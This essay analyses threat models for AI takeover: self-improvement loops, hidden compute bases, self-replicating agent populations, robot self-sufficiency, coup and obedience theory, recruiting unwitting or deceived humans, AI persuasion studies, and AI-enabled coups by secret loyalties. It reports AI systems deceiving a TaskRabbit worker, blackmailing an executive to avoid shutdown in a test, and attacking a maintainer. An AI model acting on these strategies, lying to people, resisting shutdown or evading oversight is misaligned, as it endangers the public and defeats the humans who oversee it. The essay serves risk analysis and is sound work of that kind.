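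Karnofsky suggests that the copies would work on making AI more efficient. This would create a feedback loop, because more efficient AI means more copies to do the research. According to Chan and colleagues, the loop would speed up rather than fade out if efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. Estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 doublings, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. However, the uncertainty range for two of the three fields extends below one, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the loop.

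Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies has held up fairly well, but his assumption about their quality is a bigger problem. Epoch AI warns that 7 million digital workers could not do 7 million people's jobs, because the count covers only tasks that AI can already do. Its office tests also suggest this.

On many problems, each additional worker also helps less than the one before. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for earlier steps to finish, and that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In a takeover, 20 million agents could therefore search a great many computers for weaknesses at once, but would be much less useful for deciding whether a general was bluffing.

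### Keeping the computers

People could respond to a hostile population of AI workers by switching off the data centres. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs, and that they would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run servers safely. Human allies might own the property for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's servers while its records showed them doing their assigned work.

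He thinks a modest property could house a large population, and figures on current hardware support this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the roughly 48,000 racks of Nvidia's newest chips that existed at the end of 2025 could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The estimate assumes they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model when the paper was written. At the 35 tokens a second that Epoch AI allows each user, one rack could run between 300 and 12,000 copies at once. The low end is more realistic for agents, which have to keep a lot of earlier work in memory. Ten racks would then run about 3,000 agents and use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes.

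There are also many chips outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Karnofsky points out that limiting the number of advanced AIs might not help much if spare computers are widely available, since one escaped AI could rent some and copy itself.

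But few of those computers are likely to be idle. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI was growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand grew about tenfold. In a shortage, a rogue AI has to outbid paying customers or take computing from them, and customers complain when their service slows down. Owners of expensive chips also have good reason to check how they are used. A shortage therefore makes a large theft harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent theft.

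### Money and the rest of Carlsmith's list

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI lists things such a system might want, including better abilities, secrecy, hacking, computers, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, new technology, coordination among copies and the capacity to destroy things. The list resembles Bostrom's shorter list of six superpowers, but Carlsmith uses his partly to show how many obstacles a power-seeking AI might meet.

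How much a system's hacking skill matters depends on the defences of the time, which AI may also have improved. A system trying to improve itself might need at least as much computing power as its developers used to train it. Developing new technology can require laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide.

The system can use many of these resources to get others. It can rent computers, run copies of itself on them, and have the copies earn money by selling work, investing or stealing. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. If 10,000 copies each made $20 an hour after paying for their computing, and worked eight hours a day, they would earn about $580 million a year. That could pay for many servers and helpers, but not for a modern chip factory, which costs billions.

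I doubt profits like these would last in an honest market. If anyone can have the work done by an AI for $1 to $10, customers have little reason to pay a mysterious supplier much more. A rogue AI would earn large profits only if it was better than the AI its customers could already buy, or if it broke the law. The same applies to financial trading, where it would compete with other people's AI.

A planning system that companies had already put in charge of their budgets could order equipment and rent computers with their money as part of its job, without having to earn any. Carlsmith similarly thinks an AI could control automated factories, power grids and vehicles much more easily than infrastructure that needs people to run it. How much power an AI can get therefore depends a lot on how much people have already handed over.

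### When a population of agents grows by itself

An AI population could also grow without permission if agents used hacked computers or stolen accounts to start more agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a population model from ecology to work out when such a population would grow or die out.

In the simplest version, every agent works alone. In each round, an agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of the existing agents also drop out each round because they run out of computing power or someone shuts them down. A population of *N* agents therefore gains κ*qN* and loses μ*N*, so it grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. Population size makes no difference, so a million agents below this threshold shrink at the same percentage rate as ten.

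Crawley and Tanaka now suppose that all *N* agents collaborate on one attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A larger group can explore more approaches and share what it finds, so *p*(*N*) rises with *N*. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κ*N* agents. The population grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ, so a large group can grow even if a smaller group of identical agents would not.

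Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

To find the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka start from a group of a known size *N*₀ that succeeds with probability *p*₀. They assume that the chance of failure falls by a fixed percentage each time the group doubles, and an exponent β measures how quickly it falls:

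*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

Setting this equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

*N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

Suppose the known group succeeds 10 percent of the time, μ/κ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The critical size is then (0.9/0.8)^10, or about 3.2, times the size of the known group. If that group had 16 agents, the critical size would be about 52 agents.

Suppose also that 10 percent of agents drop out each round and that each success increases the number of agents by half. Sixteen agents would gain 5 percent a round on average and lose 10 percent, so they would gradually disappear. At 52 agents, gains and losses would balance. A group of 1,600 would succeed 43 percent of the time, gaining about 22 percent a round on average and losing 10 percent.

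The result depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka use 0.035 in their own example, which raises the threshold from 52 agents to 463. Only β varies in the table.

| β | Fall in the failure rate per doubling | Critical size, as a multiple of the known group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.035 | 2.4% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | about 130,000 |

Nobody has published a good measurement of β for this kind of task. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka say its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. A developer that tested 16 agents and saw no growth could wrongly conclude that 10,000 would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and measuring how success changes.

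Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and acknowledge that it assumes computers never become scarce and the fraction of agents lost doesn't depend on the population's size. In reality, a large population is probably easier to notice.

Even a small rise in detection can limit the population's growth or prevent it. In the example with a threshold of 52 agents, if the fraction lost rises by 7 percent each time the population doubles, the threshold rises to about 82 agents and growth stops once the population reaches around 11 million. If the fraction lost rises by 15 percent with each doubling, the population shrinks at every size.

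Scarce computers would have the same effect, because only the ratio of μ to κ matters. In the example, the population could never grow if each success added 13 percent fewer agents per existing agent every time the population doubled. The number could easily fall faster. If a hacked network has room for fifty agents however many break into it, the number added per existing agent halves with each doubling.

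The model is therefore a good reason to distrust safety tests on small groups, but it is little help in judging whether a runaway population is likely. The likelihood depends on how quickly detection and scarcity increase compared with the benefits of collaboration, and the evidence on all three is poor.

### Power stations, repairs and chips

However many agents there were, they would all run on machines that people power and repair. Without grid power, a typical data centre can run on batteries for minutes and then on generators until the fuel runs out. Pumps, fans and power supplies break regularly, and technicians replace them with parts that arrive by lorry. The chips last for years, but making new ones takes some of the most complicated factories in the world, which rely on suppliers in many countries.

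An AI that killed most people early on, or frightened them into staying at home, would therefore lose the workers it needs to keep running. Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war before it has many robots, so it would probably have had no one to repair its power lines. For this reason, RAND made the ability to survive without human maintainers one of its four requirements for extinction.

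Some people think this obstacle is smaller than it looks. They imagine that everyone has died and one AI as clever as a top scientist remains, on a chip connected to a solar panel, with a couple of remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last 25 years or more. The robots could collect other chips and panels from empty buildings and build more robots from spare parts. With no competitors or customers, the AI could also make chips with simpler machines that are far too slow for a business today.

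A common reply is that each robot built from scrap would be a bit worse than the one that built it, so the process might run down before it produced a new chip. Much also depends on how much computing a human-level mind needs. The survivors could multiply quickly if one chip is enough, but if it takes thousands, a few solar panels wouldn't even run the first AI. Grok 4 and GPT-5 run in large data centres, but AI gets cheaper to run every year, so the argument for survival will probably get stronger.

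An AI would have to be very confident to risk its existence on this plan when it could wait for better robots.

### Whether a takeover needs robots that can build robots

A common argument is that an AI couldn't take over without robots, because people could stop maintaining the machines it depends on. To remove that risk, it would need robots that could replace human workers. Because robots wear out, they would also have to be able to build their own replacements, which would include running the mines, power stations and chip factories.

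Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, uses self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI progress, meaning the point at which AI could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree strongly about the timing, and Lee thinks it might never happen. One reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled workers have but can't easily write down.

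In the same interview, Cotra sets a high standard. If everyone died of a plague, the AI systems would have to keep the power plants running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. An AI with a million excellent household robots could still fail this test because it couldn't make chips, though it might have years before that became a problem.

*The industrial explosion* describes how such an economy might develop. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the number of robot factories could double about once a year. The third stage uses nanotechnology, the kind of invention that, according to the planner claim, a takeover would not need.

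Doubling every year is very fast for heavy industry, but at that rate forty thousand robots would still take 15 years to pass a billion. Using human labour to build a much larger stock of robots in the first stage could shorten this.

People would also notice an AI secretly building robot factories, and a government could bomb the factories or cut off their power long before they were finished. But an AI might not need secrecy. Companies expect to make money from robots, so they may build the whole system themselves, and an AI that needed it could help them.

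Others reply that a takeover doesn't need robots, since an AI in power could keep people working. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez summarised, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone, as a step towards a robot economy. Most people already do as their employers ask, and many would not know who had given the order.

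I think this reply is right about seizing power but less convincing about keeping it. The takeover would be incomplete if a few thousand engineers could still shut down the AI's power supply, enough of them agreed to do it, and everyone else could bear the result. Hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses depend on much the same grid, so an AI might be fairly safe for a long time without robots. But it would have to keep people paid, afraid or ignorant indefinitely, and robots would remove that need.

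### Robots in 2026

Robots are improving quickly, but they are a long way from doing this work. According to Counterpoint Research figures reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places. For comparison, the United States alone has more than 700,000 electricians.

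Factories worldwide also have more than four million industrial robots, most of them mechanical arms. They are very good at repeating one movement in one place, such as welding the same part of a car door, but people generally have to install them, reprogram them for a new product and repair them.

General-purpose robots are meant to work in places that nobody has arranged for them, but they still struggle there. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test by the American company Figure in 30 homes that were new to its robots. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. A version without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in only 9 percent. The data made a large difference, but even at the higher rate, a job made up of five such tasks would go right the first time only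 about 6 percent of the time, and mistakes in a power station would do more harm than mistakes in housework.

Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou in September, where it aims to make more than 10,000 two-legged and wheeled robots a year. Executives at Agibot, another Chinese manufacturer, said such robots would move from technical trials to large-scale commercial use in 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

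Customers are more careful. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes one of the bigger orders, in which the warehouse operator GXO would take up to 1,000 robots over four years, but only if trials succeed. Humanoids are also arriving in car factories, though experts in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) warn that they may not bring the promised gains in efficiency.

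A factory that assembles robots is the last part of a long supply chain. Its motors, batteries, bearings and chips come from other factories, and their materials come from mines. For robots to build robots without people, all of these factories and mines would need to be automated, and the slowest one would limit the rest.

Robots could be worth buying even if they stay mediocre. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized one for $20,000. It calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Today's robots can't do that, but one that worked eight hours a day at half a person's speed would still pay for itself in 250 working days, before repairs and electricity. Employers would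 have good reason to buy millions of them, and an AI that wanted a robot workforce could wait for employers to do so.

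## The human help a takeover would need

Until robots can do most physical work, whoever seizes power needs people to drive the lorries, guard the buildings and sign the orders, or at least to stay out of the way. Coup plotters need the same cooperation, so research on coups is probably the best guide to how anyone gets it.

### How ordinary coups succeed

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

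Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They backed the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh therefore rejects the common view of a coup as a violent kind of election, which the more popular side wins. He also rejects the common view of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, because both sides want to rule the country without ruining it and so seldom fight to the end.

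Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person has reason to do what the others are doing. Officers have to guess what other officers are doing. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that it is hard to tell how a coup is going while it is under way, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

Suppose that joining a coup that fails is three times as bad for an officer as opposing one that succeeds, and that the officer doesn't otherwise care who wins. Joining then makes sense only if the officer thinks the coup is more than 75 percent likely to succeed. But that likelihood depends on how many other officers join, and they are making the same calculation.

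Small differences can therefore decide the result. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example about a riot that works equally well for a coup. Suppose one of 100 officers will join whatever happens, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All 100 join. But if the officer who needed one companion needs two instead, nobody follows the first rebel and the coup fails, although the army's opinions have hardly changed.

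Plotters who understand this try to shape what officers believe about each other. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined the plotters. In the past, plotters did this by seizing the main radio station and announcing that they had won. Generals have an advantage because they have more influence over what other officers hear. In the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, Boris Yeltsin's supporters were better at shaping these beliefs than the plotters, although they had far fewer soldiers. They spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them, and the plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey.

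Seizing a station is less useful now. The Turkish officers who attempted a coup in 2016 took over a television channel and had a newsreader read an anonymous statement. Singh said on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the statement lacked credibility because nobody knew who was behind it. Meanwhile, President Erdoğan appeared on another channel through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

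Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology and civilians. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, they assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Few believed this once they knew Hitler was alive, because everyone assumed ordinary soldiers would stay loyal to him. In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo and had sympathisers among the generals. The rebels' support collapsed when the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In both cases, people's beliefs about their ruler determined which bluffs could work. Orbach also objects that seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in one country.

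About half of coups succeed. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate mostly measures how much risk plotters accept, because they wait to act until their chances justify the risk of execution. An AI that could wait safely might hold out for much better odds, but one that expected its developer to replace it next month would have little to lose and might try with much worse odds.

### Power that rests on obedience

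Singh's theory covers the few days in which officers choose sides. Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, was more interested in what happens afterwards. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that a ruler has almost no power of his own. He depends on clerks, police, engineers and tax collectors, and on a public that mostly does as it is told. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and sometimes because they don't care enough to refuse. If enough of them stop obeying, the ruler loses his power.

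A takeover can fail because people refuse to cooperate, as the Kapp Putsch did in 1920. Rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and the elected government fled. Workers went on strike, civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days, although his troops had not lost a battle.

Singh concluded that strikes and demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. Orbach notes that the Kapp Putsch falls outside Singh's data, which begin in 1950. The two views are fairly compatible if officers decide who holds the capital but whoever holds it needs everyone else's cooperation to govern.

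Singh's theory helps to explain a weakness in Sharp's. A clerk who refuses an order alone loses a job or worse, and changes nothing. Refusal only works when many people refuse together, so it is a coordination game too. A frightened population may therefore keep obeying a ruler nearly everyone hates. Strikes also do little damage to a ruler who doesn't need the strikers' work.

A hidden AI would be harder to resist. The German civil servants knew that the orders came from Kapp, but people can't withdraw their obedience from a ruler they haven't noticed. An AI that worked through a company's usual managers or a ministry's usual forms could keep people obeying out of habit for a long time.

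### A coup without a capital

The world has nearly 200 governments, nine of them with nuclear weapons, and no single capital to occupy or army that could stand aside. If an AI had to seize each of the nine nuclear-armed governments separately, with an even chance each time, it would succeed in all nine about once in 500 attempts.

The nine attempts would not be independent, though, because governments watch each other much as officers do. If several large countries had already given in, the rest might decide that resistance was hopeless, but if the first attempt failed publicly, the others would prepare. A worldwide takeover could therefore succeed or fail depending on its early results, like an ordinary coup, except that the undecided would have armies of their own. Foreign governments usually wait for a coup to end and then deal with whoever won, but they would be much less likely to wait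 if they expected to be next.

Another part of Singh's theory applies poorly to an AI takeover. An officer who joins a winning coup can expect to keep his job and live in much the same country. That would be harder to expect if an AI had overthrown the government, and people who expect to lose everything have less reason to join the winner. An AI might do better by hiding behind a human leader, whose victory would look like an ordinary change of government. It would also benefit from the leader's rank, since it has none of its own.

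However, AI could do much the same job as the old radio station. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system, and it tells all the officers at once that the coup has wide support and is already over. This is almost exactly Singh's method, and it might work better than a broadcast because each officer would receive what seemed to be private, expert advice. But it would work only inside one army, because China's officers are unlikely to consult the same system as America's.

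### People hired for small jobs

The easiest people to recruit are those who will do a small job for money without knowing its purpose. An AI only has to offer them payment and a plausible reason. They might refuse if the job looks illegal or strange, if they doubt they will be paid, or if they work out the purpose.

Companies have already built marketplaces where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) described one new site, RentAHuman, in February 2026. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries, and suggests hiring someone to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or document an event. It holds payments in escrow, which gives workers some assurance that they will be paid. But a profile costs almost nothing to create, and the number of profiles doesn't show how many jobs people have done, or how many customers were AI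 agents rather than people trying out a novelty.

An older test shows the kind of lie an AI might use to get human help. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside evaluators helped the model contact a worker on the site TaskRabbit and ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The stakes were tiny and the evaluators did part of the work, but a one-sentence lie was enough to persuade a worker who had guessed the truth.

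Plots by humans are better evidence of what unwitting helpers can do. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died within the hour. Both women said they thought it was a prank for a video show, for which North Korean agents had paid them. So people can carry out even the central act of a plot without understanding it. But the agents had met the women in person and rehearsed with them, and Malaysian police arrested both women within days.

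At $100 per errand, a planning system with a million dollars could pay 10,000 strangers to do one errand each. If one in a thousand reported something odd, there would be ten reports, and the marketplace used to hire them would have a record of every job. Strangers hired for an afternoon can move boxes and rent rooms, but they can't run a port or command a regiment. The people who can do those things already have employers who would ask questions.

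### Officials who believe a false story

Officials are more useful because they already control something. An AI would have to give them a reason to act that seemed to come from a legitimate authority or serve a legitimate purpose. They might refuse if a rule requires a second signature, or if they phone a colleague to check.

These checks sometimes fail. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues, and then transferred about $25 million to the criminals. The employee had been suspicious of the first message but believed it after seeing familiar faces on the call, so the attempt to check helped the fraud succeed.

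Persuasion by conversation is easier to measure than fraud, and researchers have measured it on a large scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive models moved opinion by about 10 to 12 points compared with a control group.

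The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values did. Additional training for persuasion raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o that was probably far larger. But tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. This weakens the case for scenarios in which an AI persuades each victim with personalized arguments, although an AI that had known someone longer might tailor its arguments better.

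The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The effect also faded. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36 and 42 percent of the change in their opinions.

Those experiments had no human persuaders for comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added them in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

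| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

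The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These exchanges were all in text, where a machine can produce far more than a person. The advantage might be much smaller in a phone call or a meeting, because nobody can take in five times as many spoken words.

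These results are weak evidence that an AI could persuade a colonel to disobey orders. The participants were paid to chat about public policy, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. An official who does something unusual risks a career, and colleagues will argue against it, as may the official's own AI assistant. An average shift of 12 points could decide a close election, but getting a ministry to help depends on whether a particular official takes a particular action.

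If Singh is right, though, a plotter may only need to change what officers expect their colleagues to do, not anyone's politics. That expectation is a belief about facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade best by making many factual claims, some of them false. No published experiment has tested whether AI can shift this kind of belief among people with something to lose. Officers could sometimes check what they had been told by phoning their colleagues, unless the AI also controlled the phones.

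### People under threat

An AI that threatens someone offers only to withhold harm. The threat works only if the victim believes that the AI can carry it out and will stop if the victim obeys. A person might refuse out of anger, because the secret the AI threatens to reveal is less shameful than the crime it demands, or because blackmailers usually make more demands once the first is met. Victims also make poor helpers, because they do as little as they can and have a strong reason to go to the police if they think they will be safe.

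The best-known evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic had models manage email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials, and several other companies' models did so nearly as often. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, and no real person was threatened. The test shows that models of that period would make such threats, but not whether the executive would have given in.

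A real case from February 2026 suggests that people may not give in when an AI pressures them. A volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, turned down code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. He wrote about the incident publicly, and the project did not add the code.

Threats against governments work differently because a government can retaliate. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the threatened side escalated in response more often than it complied. Coercion can work quickly, as when the Dutch surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, but the Germans already had an army in the country.

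### Allies and the conquistadors

The most valuable helpers would know they were helping an AI. A government losing a war, or a party that expected to lose power for good, might accept help from an AI it didn't control. The AI would have to offer them a real advantage over their rivals. They might still refuse because they feared what the AI would do to them after they won, or what their rivals would do if they found out.

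The usual historical precedent is the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that a small force can take over a large region with only a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

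Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons explain only part of this. The conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, largely because they or their countrymen had done this kind of thing before. They knew which promises they could break and how to turn local rulers against each other. They succeeded while knowing little about the places they invaded and quarrelling among themselves. Cortés even had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo infers that an AI would need roughly the advantage over us that Cortés had over the Aztecs, rather than godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

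The local allies are the most useful part of the comparison. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1 percent of the army or less. Many of these allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and probably thought they were using the Spanish. The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

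Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could look similar. Humans with AI advisers would fight humans without them. By the end, the advisers would be in charge, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who didn't.

Critics of the analogy think disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro. It killed the emperor and his heir, and the civil war that followed was barely over when the Spanish arrived. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had cut the Incas' strength by 90 percent, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. The critics answer that a society in which most people have died doesn't keep even a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command and food supply collapse. The critics' argument is stronger for Peru and probably for Mexico. But disease played no part in Afonso's victories, though these were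 much more limited. He captured ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them.

Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

He also argues that he didn't pick only the successes, because the conquerors had few failures, but that is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Spanish expeditions to the Maya lands in 1517 and 1518 met fierce resistance, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

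The analogy with Cortés is weakest on geography. The Aztecs could kill Spaniards in Mexico, but they couldn't reach Spain, which kept sending ships even when expeditions went badly. An AI has no such safe base until it has copies somewhere out of reach, because governments can find, disconnect or bomb the buildings that hold its computers.

The Tlaxcalans had also never heard of Cortés, but anyone considering an alliance with an AI today can read about what happened to the Tlaxcalans. Like another AI system, a human ally would have to trust the AI to keep its side of the deal, and the human would know even less about the AI's goals. However, desperate people do accept bad partners, and an AI that looked like an ordinary product would not have to ask for trust. A government could become its ally just by relying on it to beat a rival.

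### Replacing the helpers

All these people can refuse to help, report what they know or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove the need for them. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society whether or not the law does. AI that could do all their jobs would let a ruler govern without anyone's cooperation, so Sharp's strikers could no longer withhold work that the ruler needed.

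They worry about coups by humans, specifically heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They assume AI that is better than the best experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They describe three ways such AI makes a coup easier.

One is singular loyalty, in which the AI systems in an army or a government openly obey a single leader. This could happen without any plot. A president is usually commander-in-chief, so it sounds reasonable for military robots to follow the president's orders. If the developers train them to obey both the law and the president without deciding which comes first, the robots might obey an illegal order. A crisis makes this more likely, because people are reluctant to delay new weapons during a war to argue about such details.

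The head of an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty by having it trained to serve him while appearing to serve everybody. If AI systems do most of the company's research, that model could build the same loyalty into its successors, and they into theirs, until one of them runs an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. If the loyalty was hidden before the army became a customer, it could survive all the army's tests.

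The last route is exclusive access. A few people might control millions of copies of an AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to hack an army's robots, build their own weapons in secret, or get much better political advice. This could work even if the army hasn't deployed AI. The plotters also wouldn't need to control most of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

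Forethought also describes a less dramatic danger, in which an elected leader removes checks on his power one at a time. Officials can delay an order they think improper or tell a journalist about it, but AI systems that replaced them might do neither. The state could also use AI to enforce old laws selectively against its opponents, which it often lacks the staff to do today.

The argument is convincing about a society in which AI already does this work, but weaker about how we would get there. Soldiers and officials would have to accept being replaced, and they have the most leverage before it happens. Robots that could replace an infantry platoon, let alone the engineers who keep a power grid running, also don't exist yet. Until they do, a would-be dictator has to persuade human officers in the way that Singh describes.

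AI systems that replace people could also refuse to take part, depending on how they were trained. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so an army of them would probably refuse all together or not at all. If they all refused, a coup could be impossible, which no human army can guarantee. But AI systems often know less about a situation than a person on the spot and are easier to fool. A plotter who couldn't change the systems' loyalty might falsely tell them that the parliament had already been dissolved.

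A misaligned AI could use the same systems as a human plotter. If one model runs the drones and ministries, it makes little difference to the victims whether that model secretly obeys a person or pursues its own aims. But a human coup depends on the AI reliably doing what the plotter wants, while a takeover by a misaligned AI depends on alignment having failed without anyone noticing. Forethought considers a case where a leader stages a successful coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The AI then takes power from the leader, who has already replaced the soldiers who might have helped him.

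This makes an ambitious human perhaps the most dangerous willing ally an AI could have. In the early stages, he would supply the rank, the legal excuse and the human supporters, and he would have his own reasons to keep the project secret and remove anyone who might object.

Many of Forethought's remedies would work against both dangers. It recommends independent audits for hidden aims, off-switches that don't depend on the AI's own judgement, and a rule that no one person may command enough military robots for a coup. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several developers, so that one corrupted model can't control everything. Sharing powerful AI more widely would make it harder for one person to get far ahead of everybody else, but it would also put capable models in more places. If those models were misaligned, they would have more chances to find an ally.

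## Secrecy, detection and resistance

Anyone who helps with a takeover could expose it. The planner also has to pay people, run its agents on somebody's computers and send strangers odd requests, and the records of this activity could expose the takeover too. A plan with many parts leaves more of these records, in more places, than a single invention would.

### Traces

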